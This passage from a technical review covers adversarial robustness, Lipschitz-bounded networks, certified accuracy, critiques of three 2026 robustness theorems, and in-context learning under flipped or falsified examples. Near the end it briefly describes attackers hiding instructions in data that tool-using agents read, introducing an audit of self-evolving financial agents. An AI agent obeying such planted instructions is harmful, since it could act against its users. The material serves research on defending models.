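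Dai and colleagues tracked d₁ + d₂ while a network that resisted ℓ2 attacks learned to resist StAdv as well by training on both. The distances and the gap between the loss under attack and the clean loss both grew during the update. With the penalty, both were lower but still grew. This is fairly direct evidence that scores near the images can become more sensitive as a network learns a new defence, although the growth could also come from larger scores overall.

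### Effects of the penalty

With the penalty, training against StAdv attacks lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.84% to 62.22%, a loss of about 8 points, compared with 24 without it. The next update, against ℓ∞ attacks, lowered accuracy under StAdv from 61.50% to 47.33% with the penalty and from 54.50% to 11.17% without it. Even with the penalty, accuracy under StAdv fell to 25.77% after the ReColor update, so the penalty only slowed the loss.

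The comparison also overstates the penalty's benefit during updates, because the penalised network had been trained with the penalty initially too. That network already had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv before training on the attack, compared with 2.08% for the network without the penalty, so it had much less to learn.

Dai and colleagues isolated the update step by applying the penalty only while the network learned to resist the second attack. They tested 144 pairs of attacks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The share of images classified correctly under both attacks usually rose, by as much as 8.66 points. But accuracy under the original attack showed no clear trend, so the gain seems to come mainly from learning the new defence better rather than preserving the old one.

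On CIFAR-100, the penalty sometimes made the loss of existing robustness much worse. When a network that resisted ℓ∞ attacks learned StAdv, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks fell from 28.01% to 3.81% with the penalty and from 27.61% to 15.43% without it. The penalised network did reach higher accuracy under StAdv, at 35.21% compared with 24.29%. One would expect this pattern if making scores steadier under warping doesn't also make them steadier under ℓ∞ changes.

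Retraining on earlier attacks worked better than the penalty. It is also easier than replaying old classes, since the defender still has the images and knows how to generate the attacks. The figures below are the shares of test images that the model classified correctly under all four attacks after the last update.

| Training during updates | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.49% | 1.42% |
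| Newest attack only, with the penalty | 19.20% | 3.83% |
| A mix of all known attacks | 29.44% | 10.57% |
| A mix of all known attacks, with the penalty | 34.92% | 8.11% |

Another option is to give each attack some parameters of its own. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) adds small trainable modules to a frozen image model, and a separate router for each attack that sets how the modules are combined. After a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, accuracy under each attack was between 60.71% and 64.14%, compared with 54.82% to 57.65% for the best earlier method tested. A further network selects the router for each image, so an attacker could target that selection too, as with the choice of classifier in SHIELD.

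## Networks trained under a Lipschitz limit

A network penalized for steep scores can still become steeper if this helps it fit its data. A stricter method sets a limit on steepness in advance and enforces it at every training step. If capability requires a steep function, networks trained this way should be less capable than ordinary ones.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models and small image classifiers under a Lipschitz limit. Some of the language models predicted text about as well as an ordinary one, but only with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴.

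### Limiting the weights

The method limits the largest singular value of every weight matrix. This is hard with most optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), because a single step can change a matrix by an unpredictable amount. Newhouse and colleagues used Muon, an optimiser whose updates never have a singular value above the learning rate η, so the largest singular value of a matrix can rise by at most η per step. If weight decay also shrinks the matrix by a fraction λη at each step, the shrinkage cancels the largest possible rise when the largest singular value reaches 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a largest singular value that starts below 10 therefore never exceeds 10.

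Weight decay shrinks all the singular values by the same proportion, including small ones that don't affect the bound. The paper's method, the spectral soft cap, mostly shrinks the large ones. It replaces a matrix W by V = W − αWWᵀW, and then replaces V by V + αVVᵀV. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7%, while a singular value of 0.1 falls by only 0.0003%. At each step the method uses the smallest α that cancels the largest increase Muon could have caused in a singular value, so the limit provably holds.

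They also tested spectral normalisation, which rescales the whole matrix to bring its largest singular value down to the limit. They estimated that value with only two rounds of power iteration, and the weights ended up about 10% above the limit.

### A bound for a whole transformer

Multiplying the layers' largest singular values is not enough for a transformer, which also has residual connections and attention.

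A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, giving x + block(x). Even if the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 24 such connections could multiply the bound by 2²⁴, or about 17 million. For a network with 24 connections, Newhouse and colleagues instead used the weighted average (23/24)·x + (1/24)·block(x). If L is the bound before the connection, the bound after it is

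L · (23/24 + L_block/24),

which stays at L when the block's constant is 1.

Attention turns each token (a word or part of a word) into three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It then averages the values, with weights that depend on products of queries and keys. Because of these products, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only for inputs of limited size. If attention divides the products by the vectors' dimension, its constant is at most

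max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are the largest sizes that the queries, keys and values can have.

The calculation therefore takes two passes. The first starts from token embeddings capped at size 1 and works out how large the activations, the network's internal values, could become after each block. The second uses these sizes to bound each block's constant and combines the results. (The printed formula for feed-forward blocks divides by the activation function's maximum slope once too often. This makes the bound about 6% too low when the weight limit is 1.)

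The activations can't grow if every matrix has norm 1. With norms of 16, a feed-forward block could enlarge its input by a factor of more than 200, and even after averaging, the limit on the activations grows more than tenfold. Attention's bound contains the product of two such limits, so the network's total bound grows very rapidly with depth.

### Two image classifiers with equal accuracy

To test robustness, Newhouse and colleagues trained two small feed-forward networks on CIFAR-10. One used Muon with the soft cap and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with weight decay, and had a bound of 7,618.8. Both had about 45% clean accuracy, so at this level of capability a bound 500 times smaller did not reduce accuracy.

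They attacked 2,000 test images with ℓ2 perturbations of increasing size and plotted the results without listing the accuracies. Both networks start with about the same accuracy, but the one with the smaller Lipschitz bound keeps more of it as the attack grows. Its average probability for the correct class starts lower than the other network's but falls much more slowly.

The lower starting probability suggests that the limited network has smaller margins. If so, its certified radii are less than 500 times larger. Its bound of 15.2 isn't comparable with most published constants, because it is based on the root mean square of each vector's entries. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, converting to ordinary ℓ2 distance multiplies both networks' bounds by √(10/3,072), which gives 0.87 for the limited network and 435 for the other.

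This result fits the idea that steep scores make attacks easier. But it comes from a single pair of networks trained with different optimisers, and 45% accuracy is far below what image classifiers normally reach.

### Language models with enormous bounds

A small transformer (2 million parameters) also did well under a tight Lipschitz bound (below 2). It predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time, with a loss of 1.29. A published ordinary transformer had a loss of 1.47, but Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been well tuned.

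They then trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8, spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16, spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
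| None (ordinary transformer) | No finite bound | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a limit of 16 needed four times as much training text as the others to match the ordinary transformer.

Dividing the last limited model's final scores by 10²⁶³ would, in theory, reduce its bound to 10 without changing its accuracy, although its probabilities would become useless. The difference in bounds therefore doesn't show that 18 points of accuracy require a function 10²⁶³ times as steep. Even in the model with a bound of 10, most of that figure comes from a final step that multiplies the scores by 8. Newhouse and colleagues know that rescaling can lower the overall bound, and they were aiming for a small bound at every layer.

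The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is also far too loose to describe how the model behaves. Nonzero 32-bit floating-point numbers range in size from about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10³⁸, so no ratio of two of them can exceed about 10⁸³. If every matrix is at the limit of 16, the bound's calculation allows activations of at least 10²⁰, but the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

Small activations don't prove that the model is smooth, because a function with small outputs can still change abruptly when its input changes slightly. Measuring gradients or attacking the model would better indicate its sensitivity, but the paper reports attacks only on the image classifiers. The drop to 21.2% is more informative than the huge bounds because it shows that limiting every matrix to 1 severely restricts this architecture. It doesn't show that every function with a small Lipschitz constant would predict text so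 badly.

### Larger constants with larger margins

A limit that is too tight can even reduce certified robustness. Losch, Stutz and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training loss in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023).

Suppose the closest points of two classes are 0.3 apart and a single score separates them, positive for one class and negative for the other. If L = 1, the score can differ by at most 0.3 between those points, so at best it is +0.15 at one and −0.15 at the other. The usual loss converts a score of 0.15 to a probability of only 54%. Classifying such a point correctly therefore hardly lowers the loss, so training may not fit it and may produce a boundary that is too smooth.

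Their calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss first divides the score by the Lipschitz bound, which turns it into a distance in input space. It then divides by a width

w = ε / log((1 − p)/p),

where ε is the target radius and p is the probability that a point at that distance from the boundary still leaves for the wrong class. With ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, w is 0.0217, and a score of 0.15 becomes 6.9, or a probability of 99.9%. The rescaled score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/w, about 46. (During training the loss also subtracts the target radius, to push points beyond it.)

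On a toy problem of two interlocking crescents with a gap of 0.3, networks trained with the calibrated loss reached 100% verified accuracy. GloRo, an earlier method that trains for certified radii, produced too smooth a boundary and did not reach 100%. The table shows how results for three CIFAR-10 architectures changed when the calibrated loss replaced an earlier one.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy, radius 36/255 | Verified accuracy, radius 108/255 |
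|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 7.4 → 11.6 | 77.4% → 77.6% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 24.8% → 29.1% |
| 20 layers | 5.6 → 14.7 | 76.3% → 77.4% | 62.6% → 64.2% | 36.0% → 36.7% |
| 85 layers | 1.4 → 11.8 | 78.5% → 78.8% | 64.4% → 65.9% | 33.0% → 38.1% |

The bound and verified accuracy at both radii rose in every case, so a larger L doesn't necessarily reduce certified radii. These bounds apply to the difference between two scores, so a certificate at radius 36/255, or 0.141, requires the correct class to lead by 0.141 times the bound. For the 20-layer network, the required lead rose from 0.79 to 2.08, yet slightly more images achieved it. Margins near that threshold must have grown by at least the same factor as the bound, 2.6. Rescaling the scores would also have raised the margins and the bound by the same factor, but left verified accuracy unchanged.

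An example in *Lipschitz Thinking* shows that a large margin alone doesn't make a network robust. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but a change to the image of size at most 0.07 eliminates it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

### Verified accuracy in 2026

The calibrated loss improved verified accuracy by a few points, and larger networks have since improved it much more. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters and L fixed at 1. The weight matrices are orthogonal, so all their singular values are 1 and multiplying by them preserves distances. This avoids much of the slack in an ordinary product bound. The network mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some features one position sideways, up or down,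 instead of using convolutions.

| Dataset | Certified radius (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

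These are state-of-the-art results for networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, but the radii are small. On CIFAR-10, a change of size 36/255 spread evenly over the image alters each colour value by about two thirds of one level on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

The gap in clean accuracy is modest on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95% without generated images. It is much larger on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters reaches about 76%, compared with 57.0% for the 2-billion-parameter network with L fixed at 1.

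Mistakes in the certifying software can also inflate verified accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in the reference code for GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified. Power iteration carries a similar risk because it approaches the largest singular value from below. Stopping it early gives an L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

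### Whether the gap is a price of robustness

One possible explanation for the gap is that some tasks need a function that changes quickly, so making a network robust lowers its performance on them. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained controllers to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, a task where the best controller switches abruptly between pushing left and pushing right. With a Lipschitz bound of 4, the reward was −157, almost as good as the −153 without a limit. The limited controller also kept the pendulum up despite a delay of 0.1 seconds or a small attack on its inputs, either of which made the unlimited one fail. However, a bound of 3 made performance worse.

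Image classifiers show a trade-off too. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter design had 57.0% clean accuracy when Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% for a radius of 1. Losch and colleagues adjusted the trade-off through p. On CIFAR-10, raising p from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 68%. Verified accuracy peaked at 61.9% when p was 0.4.

The other reading is that current architectures and bounds exclude many smooth functions that could perform the task. For example, the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1, but a plain ReLU network builds it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two layers have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with largest singular value √2, so the product bound is 2. If each layer's limit is 1, the network can only produce |x|/2. A residual layer can avoid this reduction, since x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x| and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly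 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with L = 1 can approximate any single-output function with L = 1 on a bounded region. It is unknown whether this extends to functions with several outputs, as in most classifiers.

Barbara and colleagues also found that the effect of a Lipschitz limit on performance depends on how it is enforced. They trained networks to play the video game Pong with several kinds of limited layer. With bounds of 20 or less, networks using spectral normalisation or another conservative method never learned to win. Networks using the more flexible Sandwich layer still played well with a bound of 10.

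Mangal and colleagues argue that the gap isn't fundamental. They rely on Leino's 2023 result that, for well-separated classes, some accurate and robust function has a Lipschitz certificate exactly equal to the distance to the decision boundary. But a ReLU network needs more capacity to approximate this function than to represent a boundary that is robust but hard to certify. This agrees with the law of robustness, in which smoothness requires extra parameters.

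For small radii, the second reading seems more convincing. Hu and colleagues note that networks with a Lipschitz limit often fail to fit their training images, even on CIFAR-100. If those images are as well separated as the ones Yang and colleagues measured, the failure must come from the architecture or the training. Better designs and more parameters have also steadily improved results. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of networks trained without extra data, the best network from 2021 had 62.6% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, and their own had 73.2%.

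The largest networks need more training data. Hu and colleagues found that scaling up further on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy but lowered verified accuracy until they added generated images. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, doubling the training set adds only about 5% to verified accuracy. Adversarial training, which needs no Lipschitz limit, also needs more data and computing power. Its best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, after training on 300 million generated images, and a fitted trend levels off near 90%. Lipschitz certificates are therefore not the only cause of the gap in robust performance, some of which may well be unavoidable at larger radii.

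*Lipschitz Thinking* reports no known transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Menon, Franco and Günnemann replaced attention with shifts in *LipShiFT* and found that training for certified margins still strongly restricted the network. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* proves that one class of transformers with a built-in limit can approximate any function in a Lipschitz-constrained space. This is evidence against a fundamental barrier, but it doesn't show how large such a transformer must be or whether training would find the right weights.

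### More classes under a fixed limit

Each of these classifiers and language models learned all its data together. But Hu and colleagues trained the same billion-parameter design on different numbers of ImageNet classes, which shows what can happen when a network has more to learn and L can't grow. Clean accuracy was 51.7% with 400 classes and 40.2% with all 1,000. Verified accuracy at radius 1 was 30.0% with 400 classes and 21.1% with all 1,000.

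The ratio of verified to clean accuracy also fell, from 0.58 to 0.52. L was at most 1 in both networks, so a larger Lipschitz bound can't explain the difference. The margins must have been smaller relative to what the certificate required, as expected when each image has 600 more possible wrong answers. The training settings may also have differed.

No published experiment seems to have enforced a Lipschitz limit while a network learned tasks in sequence. The closest work, such as the replay method of Bonicelli and colleagues, used soft penalties that let the Lipschitz constant rise. If an experiment fixed the limit at 1, the certified radius on an old image could shrink only if its margin did. If attacks on old images that the network still classifies correctly became more successful at the same rate as in an ordinary network, growth in the Lipschitz constant would probably not be the main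 cause. The experiment would also need to measure gradients near the old images, because a network can become steeper there while staying below its limit.

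## Robot models and in-context learners

"Robustness" means something different in each of three theorems published in 2026, which explains most of their apparent disagreement about whether more capable models must be easier to fool. The first appears to show that capability and robustness draw on the same fixed resource, the second that larger models are more robust, and the third that safe behaviour is harder than ordinary behaviour to carry over to new tasks.

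### Capability and robustness as information

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's next movement. Its theorem uses two quantities from information theory to measure capability and robustness.

Entropy measures uncertainty. If an action A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy is

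H(A) = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a),

in units called nats. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, and an action that never varies has an entropy of zero. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which learning B reduces the entropy of A, on average. Suppose the correct movement is left or right with equal probability. If a robot always chooses correctly, the mutual information between its action and the correct one is 0.69 nats. If it is right 90% of the time, the figure is 0.37, and if it guesses, zero.

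Let X be the robot's observation, A\* an expert's action and A the model's action. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to produce the observation X̃, and the model responds with the action Ã. Tai defines

capability = I(A\*; A)

robustness = I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)

and proves that

capability + robustness ≤ H(A\*) + I(X; X̃).

The proof has three steps:

1. Learning the model's action can't remove more uncertainty about the expert's action than there was to begin with, so capability is at most H(A\*).
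2. Processing a signal can't add information about anything else. The model computes A from X, so I(A; X̃) ≤ I(X; X̃). It computes Ã from X̃, so I(A; Ã) ≤ I(A; X̃). Together these give I(A; Ã) ≤ I(X; X̃).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so subtracting I(A; δ) can't raise robustness.

The theorem is the sum of two inequalities, one limiting capability and the other limiting robustness. Neither limit depends on the other quantity. Any model that satisfies both limits also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem excludes nothing that the separate limits allow, including a model with both quantities at their maximum.

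The bound doesn't support Tai's conclusion that any change of architecture "must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget", because a model can maximize both at once. Suppose every image is a uniform dark grey (0.25) or light grey (0.75), with equal probability, and the correct movement is left for dark and right for light. The perturbation is random noise of at most 16/255, or about 0.06, per pixel. A model that moves right when the image is brighter than 0.5, and left otherwise, is always correct, and the noise never changes its action. Its capability and robustness are both 0.69 nats, the maximum for each. Tai's proof that the bound is achievable uses a similar case, in which the model outputs its input.

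Defining robustness as I(A; Ã) also gives odd results. A robot that always moves the wrong way under attack gets the maximum score, because its clean action can still be inferred from its attacked one, while a robot that always makes the same movement scores zero even though no attack can affect it.

Tai subtracts I(A; δ) so that a model can't score well by copying the attack into its action. But A is the action on the clean image, which the model chooses without seeing δ, so the term is positive only if the attacker adapts δ to the image. In the grey example, an attacker who always lightens dark images and darkens light ones still never changes the action. But δ now reveals the clean action, so the subtracted term is 0.69 nats and the robustness score falls to zero.

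### How far a real robot model is from the limit

Tai tested the bound on OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, using four groups of simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Under PGD attacks of up to 8/255, capability averaged 6.53 nats and robustness 1.29. The estimated limit on their sum was 3,927 nats, about 500 times the observed sum.

Most of that limit comes from image information that no action could encode. Each OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, so its entropy is at most 7 · ln 256 ≈ 38.8 nats, and robustness can't exceed that. Adding the entropy of the expert's actions, about 26 nats, gives a limit of about 65 nats. This is tighter than Tai's refined bound, which counts only the information that passes through the model's image encoder and is between 86 and 142 nats at this attack size. Even with a limit of 65 nats,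 both quantities could grow to several times their current values.

Tai found no violations of the inequality in 308 tests, most of them on a simplified mathematical model of a robot. Since the inequality is proved, only errors in estimating its terms could have produced a violation, so these tests don't show that real models face a trade-off.

The robot's success rate is a better guide to its robustness. Without an attack, the robot completed all six attempts on one group of tasks. The table shows the results as the attack grew.

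| Attack size | Attempts completed | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5 of 6 | 1.26 nats |
| 4/255 | 4 of 6 | 1.35 nats |
| 8/255 | 2 of 6 | 1.37 nats |
| 16/255 | 0 of 6 | 1.46 nats |

Six attempts is a small number, but the score rose slightly while the robot went from nearly always succeeding to always failing. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered the score from 1.37 to 0.16 nats at 8/255. The fine-tuned model may have been less robust, or its actions may have become less varied, which lowers its maximum possible score. Tai gives no success rates for the fine-tuned model, and lists the same capability, 7.54 nats, for the original model and all four defended versions. These results therefore can't show that the defence traded capability for robustness.

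The theorem also gives no reason to expect robustness to fall as a robot learns more tasks. New tasks usually make the images and the correct actions more varied, which raises both ceilings.

### Model size and examples in the prompt

Through in-context learning, a language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Bigger Is Safer* that larger models do this more robustly.

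In their mathematical setting, each task is a hidden list of d numbers, β. The prompt contains N examples, each an input x with the label x · β plus some noise, and the model must predict the label of a new input. The attacker doesn't falsify these examples, but can change which tasks the model is likely to face. The distribution of β can shift by up to ρ in Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the attacker has to move the typical β. The worst-case error is then at most

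ordinary error + C · ρ · √(d/m) + ρ²/(2√N) + a term of order 1/N.

Here C is a constant and m is the dimension of each attention head, which represents the model's capacity. If only the term containing m matters, quadrupling m doubles the shift that the model can tolerate for a given increase in error. This is the paper's square-root law. Like the law of robustness, it links greater capacity to greater robustness.

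But the term ρ²/(2√N) doesn't contain m, so the guarantee can't keep growing with capacity. With 100 examples, if the error is allowed to increase by 1, this term limits ρ to √20 ≈ 4.5, however large the model is.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the benefit of capacity. The model has one layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step, and the inputs and tasks follow Gaussian distributions. According to the first lemma, a fully trained model estimates β by ridge regression:

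β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X now holds the example inputs, y their labels, and λ depends on the noise and the spread of the tasks. This formula doesn't contain m. Two models with different head dimensions would make identical predictions and be equally robust. The lemma on sensitivity doesn't contain m either. The factor √(d/m) enters later, through what the appendix calls "scaling assumptions". Zhang and colleagues checked the derivation with the proof assistant Lean, but such a check establishes what follows from the assumptions, not whether they hold.

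In their simulations, with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m^0.45, close to the predicted m^0.5. This supports the square-root law in that setting but doesn't explain how m can matter if the ridge regression formula is right.

### False examples

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, however, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved that an attacker can force the same kind of one-layer model to make any prediction by replacing a single example in the prompt.

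This works because the trained model performs one step of gradient descent on the examples. That isn't exactly ridge regression, but the two nearly agree here when there are many examples. The model's prediction is roughly the average of the examples' labels, each multiplied by its input's similarity to the new input. Suppose there are 40 examples and the attacker controls one with a similarity of 0.5. Raising its label by 800 raises the prediction by 800 × 0.5/40 = 10. The attacker can instead keep an ordinary label and choose an extreme input.

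The two theorems are compatible because one covers examples that correctly describe an unusual task, while the other covers a false example that can be arbitrarily extreme. Ordinary least squares, a standard statistical method, is also vulnerable to such an example, so a larger model that learned to imitate it perfectly would be too.

Anwar and colleagues also fooled larger, GPT-2-style transformers. Adversarial training made the models much more robust, even when the attacker changed more examples than in training. In-context learning can therefore become more robust without a larger model.

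### What fails for real language models

Real language models use softmax attention and many layers with nonlinear blocks between them, and their tasks are rarely linear regression. Zhang and colleagues identify the ridge regression lemma as the main part of the argument that fails for these models. The head dimension, m, is also a poor measure of model size. Of the four Qwen2.5 chat models they tested, the smallest has m = 64 and the other three all have m = 128, despite ranging from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

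They tested 21 language models of up to 7 billion parameters with a different attack. The prompt contained a few texts labelled safe or unsafe, and they flipped some of the labels. For each model, they recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which it still classified new texts with more than 70% accuracy.

| Model | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.37 | 0.44 |
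| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.57 | 0.47 |

In one model family, robustness rose with size up to 3 billion parameters and then fell. In two other families, the larger model tolerated a smaller share of flipped labels. With four examples, that share fell from 0.30 for the Cerebras-GPT model with 590 million parameters to 0.20 for the one with 1.3 billion, and from 0.31 for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion to 0.22 for the one with 6.9 billion. The larger Pythia model's clean accuracy, measured with no labels flipped, was only 71%, so almost any attack would have pushed it below the threshold. Across all 21 models, clean accuracy and the tolerable share had a correlation of 0.90, so the test mostly separates models that can do the task from those that can't.

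The highest values are also hard to interpret. A model that learned what the labels mean only from the prompt should do worse than chance once more than half of them are wrong. A model that tolerates 60% wrong labels must be relying on what it learned about safe and unsafe text in training. The source of the 0.60 value is also unclear, since the experiment is described as flipping at most half of the labels.

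### Safe controllers for new tasks

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, asked why agents that behave safely on their training tasks often fail to do so on new ones. Their theorem concerns a system whose state x changes according to

next x = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. A matrix Q describes the task by setting the cost of each state, and a fixed matrix R sets the cost of actions. The best controller has the form u = Kx, with a different K for each task. An ordinary controller minimises the expected cost under random disturbances, while a safe one minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size.

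A one-dimensional example shows the difference. The next state is 0.1x + u + w, and the cost at each step is qx² + u². For small q, the best safe controller is u = −(q/0.9)·x, and the best ordinary one is close to u = −(0.1q/0.99)·x. If the task changes from q = 0.01 to q = 0.05, the safe controller's multiplier grows from 0.011 to 0.056 and the ordinary one's from about 0.001 to 0.005, so the safe controller is about 11 times as sensitive to the task.

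In general, the theorem states that

Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(ordinary),

where Lip is the Lipschitz constant of the map from Q to K, ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the matrices line up. The proof requires a system that settles quickly without control, and matrices that split the problem into separate one-dimensional ones. If ‖B‖, ‖R⁻¹‖ and α are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). That is 1.67 when ‖A‖ = 0.1, but only 0.83 when ‖A‖ = 0.2, which is too small to show that the safe map is steeper. In simulations, however, Slutzky and colleagues consistently found a larger constant for the safe map, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

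This Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity to the task description, but an adversarial attack changes what the model observes while the task stays the same. For a fixed task, sensitivity to the observed state is the size of K. In the example with q = 0.05, this is also larger for the safe controller (0.056 compared with 0.005) because it corrects more strongly for disturbances. A controller that resists physical pushes better can therefore react more to a false sensor reading.

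A steeper map should be harder to learn from a limited set of tasks. To test this, Slutzky and colleagues trained agents to imitate either a safe or an ordinary teacher, then measured how far the agents' actions were from the teacher's. The errors can be compared only within a row.

| Setting | Safe teacher: training tasks → new tasks | Ordinary teacher: training tasks → new tasks |
|---|---|---|
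| Linear control | 2.16 → 4,018 | 1.36 → 33.8 |
| Simulated quadcopter, avoiding banned regions | 0.61 → 145 | 0.33 → 24.8 |
| Simulated quadcopter, with disturbances | 0.71 → 194 | 0.33 → 24.8 |
| Language model using customer-records software | 16.5 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 16.9 |

The gap on new tasks is large in every setting, but a steeper map may not be the only cause. The language model's teacher, GPT-5.2, had the safety rules in its prompt. The student, a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, had to infer them from the teacher's actions, and the training tasks may not have revealed every rule that mattered later. Flights to new targets may also have passed banned regions that the training flights never came near. Missing information can't explain the quadcopter's errors with disturbances, because no regions were hidden there.

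These results suggest that when an agent keeps learning, its safe behaviour on old tasks may not extend to a new one. They don't show that learning the new task makes the agent less safe on the old ones, because the experiments never added tasks one after another.

| Theorem | What it calls capability | What it calls robustness or safety | Does the model learn tasks in sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
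| Tai | Information that the model's action gives about the expert's | Information that the attacked action gives about the clean one, minus what the perturbation gives | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Dimension of each attention head | Largest shift in the distribution of tasks for a given increase in error | No; it learns one task from each prompt, with fixed weights |
| Slutzky and colleagues | Performing a task well under ordinary conditions | Performing it well under the worst disturbances | No |

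## Language models and agents that keep learning

Language models often keep learning after their initial training. Companies fine-tune them for new tasks, and some agents write notes on their experience and reuse them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how this learning changes a model's resistance to attack. Few of these experiments use distances or Lipschitz constants, because neither fits language very well.

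### Why the certified radius doesn't carry over

Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, but edits to it can be counted. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measured the distance between two texts as the fewest characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. They trained convolutional text classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for this distance, so the margin of a prediction gives a number of edits that are certified not to change it. On news articles sorted by topic, verified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

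The number of edits between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "I am happy" and "I am sad". A model should treat them alike when identifying sentence structure but not when judging sentiment, so the right distance depends on the task. The paper instead measures distance between a network's internal representations. But its guarantee is probabilistic and doesn't directly identify which texts are safe.

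*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but this matters only if input vectors can be arbitrarily large. A real model's finite vocabulary limits their size, so attention is a smaller obstacle than the result suggests. For input vectors of limited size, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the constant of an attention layer grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens. A prompt 100 times as long could therefore raise it by a factor of about 10.

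The bigger problem is that attacks on language models don't have to be small. Someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot can send any text, so there is no original input to stay close to and no radius within which to certify robustness. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that people still find better attacks than automated searches do. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image models.

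### An audit of agents that learn from experience

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading a bank statement or making a payment. An attacker can manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in the data the agent reads. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (August 2026), Li and Zhu tested whether agents that learn from ordinary, attack-free work become easier to manipulate this way.

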